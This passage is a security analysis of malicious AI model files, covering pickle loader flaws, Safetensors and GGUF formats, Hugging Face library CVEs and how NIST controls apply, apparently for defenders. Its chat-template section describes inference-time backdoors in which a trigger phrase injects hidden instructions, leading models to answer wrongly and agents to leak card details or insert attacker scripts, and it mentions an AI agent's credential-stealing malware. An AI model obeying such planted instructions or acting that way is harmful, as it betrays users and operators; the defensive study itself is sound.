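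A restricted loader can also have bugs. In 2025 the security researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run commands through PyTorch's loader with the weights-only setting on. PyTorch's documentation had treated that setting as safe, according to OSV's *PyTorch* (2025). NVD's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and version 2.6.0 as fixed. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

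The restricted loader seems to have been vulnerable because it passed TorchScript files to a separate PyTorch loading function. An older version of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes TorchScript as a format that stores a model's methods as well as its parameters. The fix stopped the restricted loader from passing files to the TorchScript function. Even a perfect list of permitted pickle functions might therefore not have prevented the attack.

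The fix came out 11 weeks before the database entry of 18 April 2025, in the same release that made restricted loading the default. Anyone who had the restriction by default already had the fix. The people at risk were those who had turned on the setting in an older version and thought it protected them.

Zhou found a second flaw, which affected the new default. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes malicious files that could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code in any version before 2.10.0. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), the loader did not check that an opcode for changing dictionaries was acting on a dictionary, or that the stated amount of data matched what the archive contained. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation as of 30 January 2026. An organization that relies on the weights-only loader therefore needs version 2.10.0 or later,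 and a rule that only requires the setting to be on would still allow vulnerable versions.

PyTorch now warns that memory corruption may still be possible and that the loader does not stop files designed to crash a program or exhaust its resources. A tampered Python installation can defeat the loader even if the loader has no bugs, as Pradhan and colleagues showed with the version of ShadowPickle that replaces a standard Python module.

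### Rebuilding a clean file

Some organizations already use content disarm and reconstruction for email attachments and uploaded documents. The software treats every file as suspect, extracts the parts the recipient needs and builds a new file from them. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) applied the idea to pickle and PyTorch files in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*. They have filed for a patent on their method, so they have a commercial interest in its success.

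Their tool loads the file with a modified pickle machine. When the file reaches a REDUCE opcode, the tool checks both the function and its arguments against a set of rules. An ordinary restricted loader stops at the first forbidden import, but this tool can block the call and continue loading the file. It then saves the recovered contents as a new pickle or, for more safety, as a Safetensors file. The researchers check the result with Fickling.

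The study, published in March 2025, reports that the tool disarmed all the attacks. The main test used 61 malicious files that Zhao and colleagues had found on Hugging Face, 26 of them plain pickles and 35 PyTorch files. Gilkarov and Dubin added two files from another researcher's demonstrations of how to bypass the hub's scanner. They ran the tests in an isolated virtual machine and watched for signs that an attack had succeeded.

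The figure covers disarming. Reconstruction was much less successful, and only 19 of the 61 files (31%) could still be loaded afterwards, nine of them pickles and ten PyTorch files. Fickling had put 35 of the 61 in its most severe category, and the tool recovered two of those. One reason is that an attacker who uses `__reduce__` replaces the instructions for rebuilding an object with a malicious call, so once the tool blocks the call, there are no instructions left for rebuilding the object.

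The failed reconstructions matter little, since few organizations would want weights from someone who had put malware in the file. A successful reconstruction can do harm if the tool removes the payload without reporting it and staff go on trusting the publisher. An organization that uses this method should log every blocked call and investigate the file's source if a call looks suspicious.

Two older restricted loaders in the same study also stopped all the attacks, but they recovered none of the files. The perfect disarm rate also depends on the rules. One of the example rule sets permits NumPy but blocks a particular dangerous function in it. Attackers could look for other dangerous functions in a library that large, as Liu and colleagues did when they searched for gaps in scanners.

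Gilkarov and Dubin tested the tool on 129 harmless PyTorch models for images, text and audio, and all of them loaded. These were probably easy cases, since the two older loaders also loaded them all and many were standard designs such as AlexNet and BERT. The result doesn't show that the tool could handle the YOLO or flair models that caused trouble for PickleBall.

Fickling was of limited use as a final check because it rated the rebuilt PyTorch models "likely unsafe", the same rating it gives ordinary harmless PyTorch models. The recipient of a rebuilt pickle therefore still has a file that a scanner can't clear, which is a good reason to choose Safetensors for the output.

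### Choosing between refusals, exceptions and conversion

The weights-only loader takes the least effort when it works, because PyTorch users already have it and it accepts most popular pickle-only repositories. If an organization imported 100 of these repositories, it could expect the loader to reject about 15, which would then need an exception, a different model or a conversion. PickleBall would reduce that number, but somebody would have to maintain a list for each library.

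Exceptions to restricted loading are few but need care. Approving one function for one file keeps most of the protection, whereas unrestricted loading removes all of it. An approval can become out of date because the function's behaviour depends on the installed version of the library, so a sensible exception would name the exact file, function and library version.

Once a model's weights have been converted to a data-only file, the computers that use the model never have to open the pickle. But somebody has to open it once to make the new file. If the converter uses the weights-only loader, it will reject the same files as before, including the ones that most need converting. If it uses unrestricted loading, a malicious file will run its code on the machine doing the conversion.

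Conversion can also lose parts of a model. A Safetensors file can't store a whole model object, so the recipient needs trusted code to recreate the model around the weights. Some model owners in Casey and colleagues' study complained of faulty conversions. Staff should compare the old and new versions on the same inputs before using the new one, and should run the old version only on the conversion machine.

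### Converting on an isolated machine

PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, advises users to run untrusted models in an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. Converting model files requires at least as much isolation, because it involves opening files that nobody has cleared as safe. The attacks found on Hugging Face show which kinds of isolation matter.

Many of those attacks needed a network connection. A reverse shell has to reach the attacker's server, and several other payloads downloaded their main program. Allowing connections only to Hugging Face would not be enough, since the AI agent's malware in November 2026 was built to upload stolen data to a repository there. A separate computer should download the model and pass it to the conversion machine, which then needs no network access.

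The machine should also hold no sensitive data. The agent's malware searched for passwords and access keys in the computer's settings, where developers often keep credentials for their model hub or cloud service. An engineer who converted a file on an ordinary work computer could expose these credentials even if the conversion succeeded.

A virtual machine is better than a container, because one version of the malware in the October 2026 mining campaign could break out of a container. The conversion machine doesn't need a graphics processor, since PyTorch can load the weights into ordinary memory. After each conversion, staff should copy out only the new file and delete the virtual machine, so malicious code from one model can't tamper with the next.

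Even on an isolated machine, code that runs during conversion could change the weights or save another type of file under a Safetensors name. A second machine that has never opened the pickle should therefore check the new file's format before anyone loads it.

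## Safetensors and GGUF: what the formats prevent and what they leave open

A program can confirm that a file is in Safetensors format by reading a short header and checking a few numbers. The format has no instructions to run, so loading the weights does not run code from the file unless the loader has a bug. GGUF also stores weights as plain data, but a GGUF file usually includes a script, and an attacker can attach a program to the end. Neither format restricts the other files that come with a model. In 2026 researchers disclosed five flaws in Hugging Face's libraries that could let an attacker run code regardless of the weights' format.

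### A Safetensors file, byte by byte

A Safetensors file consists of the header's length, the header and the weights. The library's source file *tensor.rs* includes a complete 84-byte example that stores one tensor, a 2-by-2 grid of 32-bit whole numbers.

| Bytes | Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Length of the header | 60 |
| 9 to 68 | Header, written as JSON text | Name "test", type I32, shape 2 by 2, data offsets 0 and 16 |
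| 69 to 84 | Weights | Four numbers of 4 bytes each |

The two offsets mark where the tensor's data starts and ends. According to the safetensors format description, they are relative to the start of the weights, not the start of the file.

The loader first reads the length, 60, and rejects the file if the header would be longer than 100 million bytes or run past the end of the file. It then reads the next 60 bytes as JSON. For each tensor, it calculates how much space the numbers need, here 2 × 2 × 32 bits, or 16 bytes, and checks that the offsets are exactly that far apart. The first tensor must start at 0, and each later one must start where the previous one ended. Finally, the loader adds up the three parts (8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes) and stops with an error if the file is a different size, even if only one byte has been added to the end.

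None of these steps looks up a function named in the file. In a pickle, the name `exec` after an import opcode makes the machine fetch that function. In a Safetensors header, `exec` could only be a label, such as a tensor's name, because the header contains only names, sizes, positions, optional text notes and number types that must come from a fixed list.

The ban on gaps and leftover bytes means that every byte belongs to the header or to a declared tensor, which leaves no room for a second file that another program might open. But the loader does not check whether the numbers make sense as weights, so an attacker could still declare a program's bytes as an extra tensor or hide data inside real weights. Düzgün traces the second method to EvilModel, a 2021 study that wrote malware into the least significant bits of a model's numbers. Data hidden either way does nothing until another program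 extracts and runs it.

### What the security audit found

Hugging Face, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI ordered an outside audit before making Safetensors their default format, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Two consultants from Trail of Bits examined the library for a week in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, of which three were rated medium severity, three low and three informational, and one was left unrated. None of the ten would let a Safetensors file run code through the library's own loading steps.

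The most important problem was that the loader accepted extra bytes after the last tensor. An attacker could attach a Keras model to a Safetensors file so that one program would load the harmless model and another would load the malicious one. The auditors demonstrated this with their own report, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive containing four such double files. Hugging Face then changed the loader to reject extra bytes, but versions from before the audit lack this protection.

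Another problem was that a script for converting PyTorch files to Safetensors opened the old file with unrestricted pickle loading.

The auditors counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. Hugging Face had to leave the tenth, which concerned empty tensors, because PyTorch produces models that contain them. Some of the fixes were modest. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message to the conversion script, and for two other problems it only improved the documentation.

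JSON's rules do not settle what happens when a safetensors header lists the same name twice. Hugging Face's loader rejects such a file, but the auditors found other software that silently keeps the first or the last entry. An organization that uses several programs could therefore load two different sets of weights from the same file, so it should check files with the loader it will later use to run them.

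The one-week audit is good evidence because the format is so small, though it cannot prove that the library has no bugs. The library is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors unless programmers switch off its checks, and the auditors found no code in the core library that does so. PyTorch's restricted loader, by contrast, has to imitate a whole pickle machine safely, and it has had two serious flaws.

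### GGUF's layout and the space after the weights

GGUF is designed to hold everything a program needs to run a model in a single file. Its specification, *gguf.md*, comes from the project behind ggml, a library for running models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF", a version number, and the number of tensors and metadata entries. The metadata entries follow, each with a name, a type and a value. A table then lists the name, shape, number type and position of every tensor. The weights come last, with each tensor padded to a multiple of 32 bytes by default, so the 16-byte tensor from the Safetensors example would take up 32 bytes.

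Like the Safetensors loader, the GGUF loader copies values into place and does not call functions named in the file. One metadata entry gives the model's architecture, such as "llama", and the program uses its own built-in code for that architecture. A GGUF model therefore needs no Python files from its publisher, an advantage over many Safetensors models.

GGUF is less strict about where the file ends. The version of the ggml reader included in Firefox adds up the padded sizes of the tensors, reads that many bytes and stops, without comparing the total with the size of the file. If someone attached a 1-megabyte program to a 5-gigabyte model, the model would load and produce the same output as before. The Mir2k models found in November 2026 hid a trojan this way.

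A checker can easily find an attached program by calculating where the last tensor ends and seeing whether the file continues. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does this without running anything and can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. The programs that run GGUF models could also refuse files with leftover bytes, as the Safetensors loader has done since its audit.

### Instructions the user never sees

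A chat template is harder to check because it is supposed to be a program. It builds the text that the model receives, adding special markers to show which parts come from the user, the model and the system message (the operator's instructions). Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, because they need both for features such as tool use.

An attacker can add their own condition to the template. For example, a poisoned template could check for the phrase "Please answer precisely" in a user's question and, if it is there, insert a system message telling the model to give a wrong answer. The user would not see that message. Without the phrase, the template produces the same text as the original, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the change.

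This differs from an older danger, in which the template itself ran code. In 2024 a researcher showed that llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running GGUF models, processed templates without restrictions, so a template could run any command. The developers fixed this by confining templates to a sandbox, but a sandbox does not stop a poisoned template that only adds text, as the Mir2k and timdedid templates did.

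Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested how well such hidden instructions work on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the poisoned one, in each case with and without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers.

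Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the poisoned template and its trigger phrase were both present. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Larger Llama models followed the hidden instruction more faithfully. The 1-billion-parameter model still answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 7% for the 8-billion model and 0.2% for the 70-billion model. Some models resisted better, such as Qwen3-4B, which kept 68% accuracy. The researchers suggest that models that follow instructions well are easier to misuse in this way, but acknowledge that their study does not prove the cause.

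In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. Models did so 90% of the time when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 80%, which is true only of the first two cases.

The researchers also ran the attack on four programs for serving models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. They tried three of the 18 models on all four, and success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. Switching to a different program is therefore no defence, since each one runs the same template before the model reads anything.

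The tests with AI agents are the most relevant to the security of the host computer. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a poisoned model and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials, the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In another case, a developer asked a coding agent to make a website "production ready", and the agent added a link to the attacker's script, which would then run in visitors' browsers.

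Larger tests used two standard sets of agent tasks. On one set, the hidden instruction succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. On the other, one defence, which added warnings to the prompt, cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent could then no longer complete any ordinary tasks. Hidden instructions are therefore a less dependable way to run code than a malicious pickle.

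Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned models the researchers uploaded. The researchers had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025, and the company decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

### Checking a template

Safetensors models have the same problem because they have templates too. *BadTemplate* (2026) notes that a template usually comes with the tokenizer, the component that turns text into numbers for the model. Düzgün adds that in a Safetensors repository the template is normally in a separate text file. Staff can open and read that file, whereas a GGUF template is inside a binary file that may be several gigabytes.

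Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a downloaded template with the original developer's version, and they released a tool that does this for GGUF files. In their tests, the malicious addition was fewer than ten lines in templates that can run to hundreds, so it is easy to miss when reading but obvious in a line-by-line comparison. They warn that the comparison would also flag every harmless customization, which they think makes it impractical on a large scale.

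This objection is weak for an organization that imports only a few models, because staff could replace any altered template with the developer's original and see whether the model still works. Even reviewing templates across all of Hugging Face may take less work than the number of files suggests. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files there but only 3,130 distinct templates. A reviewer could approve each common template once and recognize later copies by their fingerprints.

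### Python code beside the weights

The larger gap is in the code that rebuilds the model, which, as Casey and colleagues point out, a Safetensors file cannot hold. For common designs, that code is already in transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. For a new design, the publisher can put Python files in the repository. An `auto_map` entry in the model's configuration file then specifies the file and the class that builds the model.

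The library runs these files only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`, the setting the October 2026 mining campaign relied on. The setting is off by default, and while it is off, the library uses only its own code.

People have good reason to switch it on, since some new models do not load otherwise. But this is a broader permission than approving one function for PyTorch's restricted loader, because it allows any code the publisher has written to run. The publisher can also change the files later. An organization that needs such a model should read the Python files and load the model from its own fixed copy.

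### Flaws that ran code despite the safeguard

Researchers showed several times in 2026 that a model could be unsafe to load with then-current software even when `trust_remote_code` was off. Many organizations treat turning it off as enough to make loading safe.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the best-known case, CVE-2026-4372. An internal field in a model's configuration file could point to a separate repository of add-on code, which the transformers library would download and run without prompting the user, even with the safeguard in place. The model's own repository needed no Python files. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* reported on 4 June 2026 that the flaw affected even organizations that followed Hugging Face's security advice.

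The attack worked only on computers that also had an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions in the six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. Probably far fewer computers were exposed, therefore, than the first figure suggests. But Pluto Security says that kernels is common on servers with graphics processors, and that these servers often hold valuable credentials.

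A second flaw in transformers, CVE-2026-5241, involved LightGlue, a model for matching images. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), version 5.2.0 let the value of `trust_remote_code` in the downloaded configuration file override the user's choice, so an attacker could allow remote code to run even if the user had not.

The other three entries concern diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. Researchers at Zafran Security published them on 27 July in *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026). *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) attributes all three to the library checking for custom code at one point and loading it at another.

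| Flaw | Affected versions | How code got past the safeguard | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with kernels installed | The configuration file pointed to add-on code in another repository | 5.3.0 (4 March 2026) |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The library ran a file with a particular name, although the user had requested no custom code | 0.38.0 (1 May 2026) |
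| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The repository's files could change between the check and the loading | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The check was part of the download step, so other ways of loading skipped it | 0.38.0 |

Sources disagree about the affected versions in the first row. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42943* (2026) lists every version of transformers before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, while Pluto Security found that the dangerous code first appeared in 4.56.0. Either way, the remedy is to install 5.3.0 or later.

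Some of the flaws in diffusers were harder to exploit than others. For CVE-2026-45804, the attacker had to change the repository within about 0.3 seconds, and only a user's first download was vulnerable. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) includes an assessment from the US agency CISA that lists a demonstration of the attack but no use in real attacks. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* describes a simpler attack that worked on an ordinary load.

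GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) covers three variants, one of which affected models loaded from a local folder. An organization that takes the sensible precaution of downloading models on one computer and loading them on another would have used this route. Copying a model to an isolated network limits what malicious code can reach, but it would not have stopped the code from running.

Hugging Face fixed the diffusers flaws by moving the check to the step that loads the code. This fix should last, because any new way of loading would have to pass through the same step. But Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged, so further fixes are likely.

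Organizations that wait for a public warning before they update can remain vulnerable for months after a fix is available. The record for CVE-2026-45804 appeared on 15 July, more than ten weeks after the fix. Pluto Security published its report three months after the fix for CVE-2026-4372. Nearly three months after that fix, about 23% of weekly transformers downloads were still vulnerable versions.

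### What a "Safetensors only" rule guarantees

There is a strong case that requiring Safetensors is enough to solve the problem of malicious code in model files. Scanning a pickle involves guessing its purpose, and a restricted loader needs a list that someone must maintain. A Safetensors file either passes or fails a few arithmetic checks, so users have no suspicious functions to review and no alarms to ignore. The format has passed an independent audit, and it joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) credits it with preventing the risk of arbitrary code execution. On this view, `trust_remote_code` is an adequate control for the Python files, and the flaws of 2026 were ordinary bugs that needed only routine fixes.

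The argument is right about the weights, because a Safetensors file cannot specify code for the computer to run when staff load it with a current version of the official library. The rule would therefore have stopped the attacks that relied only on a pickle stream.

It does not hold for the model as a whole, because the software needs a configuration file and a tokenizer as well as the Safetensors file to run a language model. In CVE-2026-4372, the attacker only had to supply a configuration file. The rule would also have left in place the Python files and the chat template in the AI agent's fake Llama model.

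| Route | Does the rule stop it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle stream | Yes, if no pickle copy remains in the folder | Delete files in other weight formats |
| Program attached after the weights | Yes, with a loader from after the 2023 audit | For GGUF, compare the file's size with the end of the last tensor |
| Python files in the repository | No | Remove them, or review them as software |
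| Configuration file that exploits a library flaw | No | Use transformers 5.3.0 and diffusers 0.38.0 or later, and block network access during loading |
| Hidden instructions in a chat template | No | Use the original developer's template, and limit what agents may do |
| Data hidden among the weights | No, but it cannot run by itself | Allow no other program from the same source |

Removing Python files from the model's folder and blocking network access are worth doing even on updated software. All five flaws needed Python code from either that folder or the internet. Judging by the published descriptions, the two measures together would have stopped all five, even before anyone knew the flaws existed. The version requirements are a second layer of protection, and an organization will have to raise them as researchers find new flaws.

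Banning GGUF would bring less benefit than banning pickle because GGUF, like safetensors, stores weights as plain data, its main weakness is easy to check for, and the programs that run it do not need the publisher's Python code. An organization could reasonably accept GGUF files after checking their length and template.

Models that need their own Python code cannot meet these rules. Staff would have to choose another model, wait until the library supports the design, or review and approve the code as they would any other outside program.

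## Whether SI-3 and software allow-listing cover model files

SI-3, the federal control for malicious code protection, covers model files of every format because it requires organizations to scan files from outside and exempts no file type. But it does not require a scanner that can read pickle files, so an organization can satisfy its wording with antivirus software that seldom recognizes a malicious model. Software allow-listing, under control CM-7(5), covers model files less well. It restricts which programs may run, and a list that approves Python does not stop Python from carrying out the instructions in a pickle file. Officials have linked both controls to AI models in recent documents without explaining how either applies to a weights file.

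### What the controls require

SI-3, CM-7 and SC-18 (the mobile code control) are in NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. NIST published the current revision in 2020 and last updated it on 27 August 2025, with release 5.2.0. NIST's list of changes in that release includes none of the three controls, and its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* confirms that the baselines stayed the same. The wording of all three controls is therefore older than Safetensors, which came out in 2022.

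Each control has a statement, which sets the requirement, and a discussion, which explains the requirement without adding to it. Many statements have blanks for each organization to fill in, such as how often to scan. A number in brackets after a control's code marks an enhancement, an addition that makes the control stricter or more specific.

| Control | What an organization must do | NIST baselines that include it |
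|---|---|---|
| SI-3, malicious code protection | Detect and remove malicious code at the system's entry and exit points, and scan files from external sources | Low, moderate, high |
| CM-7(5), authorized software | List the programs that may run, block all others and review the list regularly | Moderate, high |
| CM-7(7), code execution in protected environments | Run binary or machine-executable code only in isolation and with approval, if it has little or no warranty or comes without source code | None |
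| CM-7(8), binary or machine-executable code | Ban such code, except for a compelling mission need that the authorizing official approves | None |
| SC-18, mobile code | Decide which mobile code is acceptable, and authorize, monitor and control its use | Moderate, high |
| SC-18(4), prevent automatic execution | Stop mobile code from running automatically in chosen applications, and require some action before it runs | None |

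A civilian agency's low-impact system therefore has to meet SI-3 but none of the others, unless the agency adds them. Baselines for Defense Department systems come instead from CNSSI 1253, which uses controls from the same catalogue.

### SI-3 covers files of every type

The control's statement has four parts, according to CSF Tools' *SI-3*, a public copy of the control. An organization must install protection where files enter and leave the system and keep that protection up to date. It must configure the protection to scan the system periodically and to scan external files as staff download, open or execute them. It must also deal with false alarms and their effect on the system's availability.

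Under SI-3, whether a file needs scanning depends on where it came from. The statement does not mention file types, so a model downloaded from Hugging Face counts as a file from an external source whether it is a pickle or a Safetensors file. The word "opened" covers loading a model, because loading opens the file even though users don't run a pickle as a program.

In its discussion of SI-3, NIST adds that malicious code can be inside compressed or hidden files, or concealed in files through steganography (hiding data inside other data). The control therefore applies when a pickle stream is inside a PyTorch archive or when malware is hidden in a model's weights.

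The fact that a model is data is a poor reason to exclude it from SI-3, because antivirus programs have long scanned other data, such as documents and pictures, for code that an attacker has put in them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* also gives general support for coverage. It describes the catalogue as a foundation for managing risks to AI systems and components with methods similar to those for any software.

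SI-3 can cover a file without banning it. The control concerns malicious code, and a pickle that only rebuilds a model is not malicious, even though it imports and calls functions. An organization can therefore import pickle files and still comply. Some scanners treat every file that could run code as an attack, but the organization does not have to.

### Ordinary antivirus can meet the wording

The case against a stricter reading of SI-3 is stronger. The control lets each organization choose signature-based protection, non-signature-based protection, or both. A signature is a pattern taken from known malware, so signature-based software is poor at finding a new payload in an unfamiliar format. NIST moved non-signature-based detection into the main control from a separate enhancement in the previous revision of the catalogue, but only as an option.

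Suppose an agency has antivirus software on every workstation, updates it daily and scans every download. An engineer downloads a malicious pickle file, the software scans it and finds nothing, and the engineer loads it. The agency has still met the statement's requirements, which don't include a minimum detection rate. This could realistically happen, because antivirus software rarely flagged the demonstration attacks in Pradhan and colleagues' study.

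A strict assessor could reply that the statement requires protection "to detect and eradicate malicious code", and that software unable to read a pickle cannot detect anything in one. On this view, a scan that cannot find the problem is not a scan in the sense NIST intended. But it is hard to keep this argument from applying to other scanners, since every scanner misses something. NIST accepts this in the discussion, where it advises organizations to rely on other controls, such as configuration management, trusted procurement and monitoring, when detection fails.

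That advice offers a sensible way to apply SI-3 to models. An agency that knows its antivirus software cannot read pickle could add a scanner that can, accept only Safetensors files, or use a restricted loader. It could then explain in its security plan that this covers the gap. SI-3's wording permits these measures but does not require them, so an agency that has never considered model files may also be compliant.

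Some military systems cannot be scanned as freely as others. For operational technology (computers that control physical equipment), CSF Tools' copy of SI-3 advises organizations to check that malware protection will not disrupt the equipment, and suggests sending an alert instead of quarantining a file. The Defense Department classes weapons as control systems, so a program that puts a model on a weapon may have to scan the model thoroughly beforehand, on another computer.

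### Approving Python approves what a pickle tells it to do

CM-7(5) requires an organization to block every program that is not on its approved list. Its apparent advantage over scanning is that nobody has to recognize an attack, but it has a weakness because of how computers load models.

Typical allow-listing software checks programs and code libraries as they start. When an engineer starts Python, the software finds Python on the list and lets it run. Python then opens the model file, which the operating system handles as an ordinary file read, so the allow-listing software does not check it. If the file is a pickle containing an opcode that calls a dangerous function, the function runs inside Python, which the organization has already approved.

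What happens next depends on the payload:

- **It starts a new program.** The fake DeepSeek-R2 model installed a cryptocurrency miner. The miner would not be on the list, so the software should block it.
- **It starts a program that is already approved.** A reverse shell can use the computer's own command-line tools. Many organizations approve these because their administrators need them.
- **It does everything inside Python.** Python can read access keys from the computer's settings and send them over the network without starting another program, so the allow-listing software has nothing further to check.

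Allow-listing therefore limits the damage from some malicious models but does not control which models staff can load. It also does not control the Python scripts that come with some models, at least when the allow-listing software checks only the interpreter and not the scripts it runs.

One can reasonably argue that CM-7(5) should cover the pickle itself, because the control applies to programs and Python's own source code describes a pickle as a program. NIST's discussion of the control also suggests that organizations can break software into smaller parts, including scripts, modules and libraries, and control each part. A pickle stream could be one of those parts. Engineers at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, go further and define an AI model as "a software program and its algorithms" in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025).

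The opposing argument is that nearly all of a typical model file consists of numbers, and that people approve programs, not the files those programs open. The definition in the US Defense Department's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) is closer to this view, because it describes a model as consisting of an algorithm and a data set. The breakdown into smaller parts is also only a suggestion. An organization may list pickle files under CM-7(5), but it can meet the requirement with a list of ordinary programs.

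PyTorch's restricted loader comes closer to the purpose of CM-7(5) than most allow-listing software, because it applies CM-7(5)'s rule for software on a computer to the contents of a pickle file. Someone could still open the file with Python's ordinary pickle loader, so the restriction protects better against accidents and unsafe software than against a determined employee.

### Listing models by hash

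One remedy is to put the model files themselves on the approved list. Staff would inspect a model, record a hash of each file and allow the loading software to open only files whose hashes are on the list. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one byte produces a different hash.

An organization that had used a hash to approve the first version of the two Mir2k models from November 2026 would have refused the later version with the malicious chat template. But it would already have approved a file containing the trojan, because a matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone approved it.

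Allow-listing software that doesn't check ordinary file reads won't check a model's hash when the model is loaded. The organization could add a hash check to its own loading program, but an engineer could bypass that program by opening the file directly in Python. A more dependable arrangement is to keep approved models in a folder that only a few people can change, and to prevent the account that runs models from reading model files anywhere else.

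The allow-list must cover every file in the model, because a list of only the weights would miss a malicious configuration file. The libraries that load the model also need fixed versions.

Maintaining the list should be easy for an organization that imports few models. Ten popular repositories that use pickle would need roughly 100 entries, plus entries for the configuration files and templates. It is harder for a team that trains its own models, because every saved copy has a new hash. That team could have its training system cryptographically sign each file and set the loader to accept only files with a valid signature.

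Hash lists are worth having as a record of what staff inspected and as protection against later changes. They do not replace the inspection.

### Code without a warranty or source code

CM-7(7) and CM-7(8) are stricter than CM-7(5), and both cover "binary or machine-executable code". The phrase could mean only instructions for the computer's processor, which a pickle does not contain, or it could also include instructions for a virtual machine, such as the one in Python that runs pickles.

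Under the broad reading, CM-7(8) would require an agency to have a compelling mission need and its authorizing official's approval for almost every pickle file on a public hub, because publishers of free models usually disclaim any warranty. An agency that adopted CM-7(8) could reasonably apply it to pickle files and exempt Safetensors files, which contain no instructions.

CM-7(7) is more practical because it allows the code to run in an isolated physical or virtual machine if a designated person approves. An agency could apply it by opening pickles only on an isolated conversion machine and letting other computers load only the converted files. No NIST baseline includes either enhancement, so a civilian agency would have to choose to add them.

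### Pickle as mobile code

A rule about pickle fits better under SC-18, which covers mobile code, meaning code that comes from elsewhere and runs without anyone deliberately installing it. NIST's description extends to any program or content that can travel over a network and run on another computer, which includes a pickle from a public hub, although its examples are mainly web technologies such as JavaScript.

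An engineer's choice to load a model doesn't rule out treating the code inside it as mobile code. Scripts on web pages count as mobile code even though people choose to visit the pages, because visitors are choosing to read a page, not to run a program. An engineer who loads a pickle is likewise choosing to use a model. Python packages are different because staff install them on purpose.

A more serious problem is that SC-18 lets each organization decide what mobile code is acceptable. If an organization's policy mentions only browser scripts and office macros, the control doesn't require it to add pickle. SC-18 therefore covers pickle well only if the organization has thought about the issue.

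The enhancement SC-18(4) requires an organization to stop mobile code from running automatically in chosen applications and to require some action before the code runs. PyTorch's restricted loader and the `trust_remote_code` setting in Hugging Face's transformers library already work this way. An organization could name both in its policy and require a reviewer's approval to override either one. It would also need to keep the libraries up to date, because several flaws in 2026 let code run with the safeguards on.

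SC-18 can also cover chat templates, which a program allow-list would not check. A policy under SC-18 could accept Safetensors weights, accept GGUF files that use the original developer's template, and forbid pickle files outside the conversion machine. The policy would fit on one page and apply whether or not a model counts as software.

### The Defense Department's tables

The Defense Department's guide, dated 14 July 2025, includes tables that match security controls to stages in an AI system's life. Each table has one column for the infrastructure that hosts a model and another for the model itself. The department says the most significant change from the first version, published a year earlier, is the addition of controls for assessing models.

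For AI models, the tables list CM-7(5), SC-18 and SC-18(4) in both development and deployment. They list CM-7(7) and CM-7(8) only in development, and SI-3 only in deployment. SC-18 and its enhancements appear for models but not for infrastructure, even though browser scripts, the usual kind of mobile code, would normally fall under infrastructure. This is some evidence that the department had code inside or alongside models in mind.

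The evidence is weak, however, because the column for models also includes controls that make no sense for a file of weights, such as limits on failed log-on attempts and the use of government identity cards to log on. The department seems to have been thinking of a model as a running service at least part of the time, so an entry in this column does not prove that the control applies to a downloaded file.

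The absence of SI-3 from the development table is odd, because malware scanning would be most useful during development, when engineers are most likely to download models from public hubs and try them out. The department gives no reason. The threats it lists for that stage are poisoned training data, unauthorized access, faulty configuration and theft of training data, none of which involves a downloaded model that attacks the computer. A table for the earlier design stage lists the threat that an attacker could compromise the model itself, but the controls there concern suppliers, the model's origin and signs of tampering.

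The omission does not exempt development systems from SI-3. DoD calls the guide's tables a starting point and lets each program decide which of the listed controls are suitable. Separately, it requires all its systems to implement the controls in CNSSI 1253.

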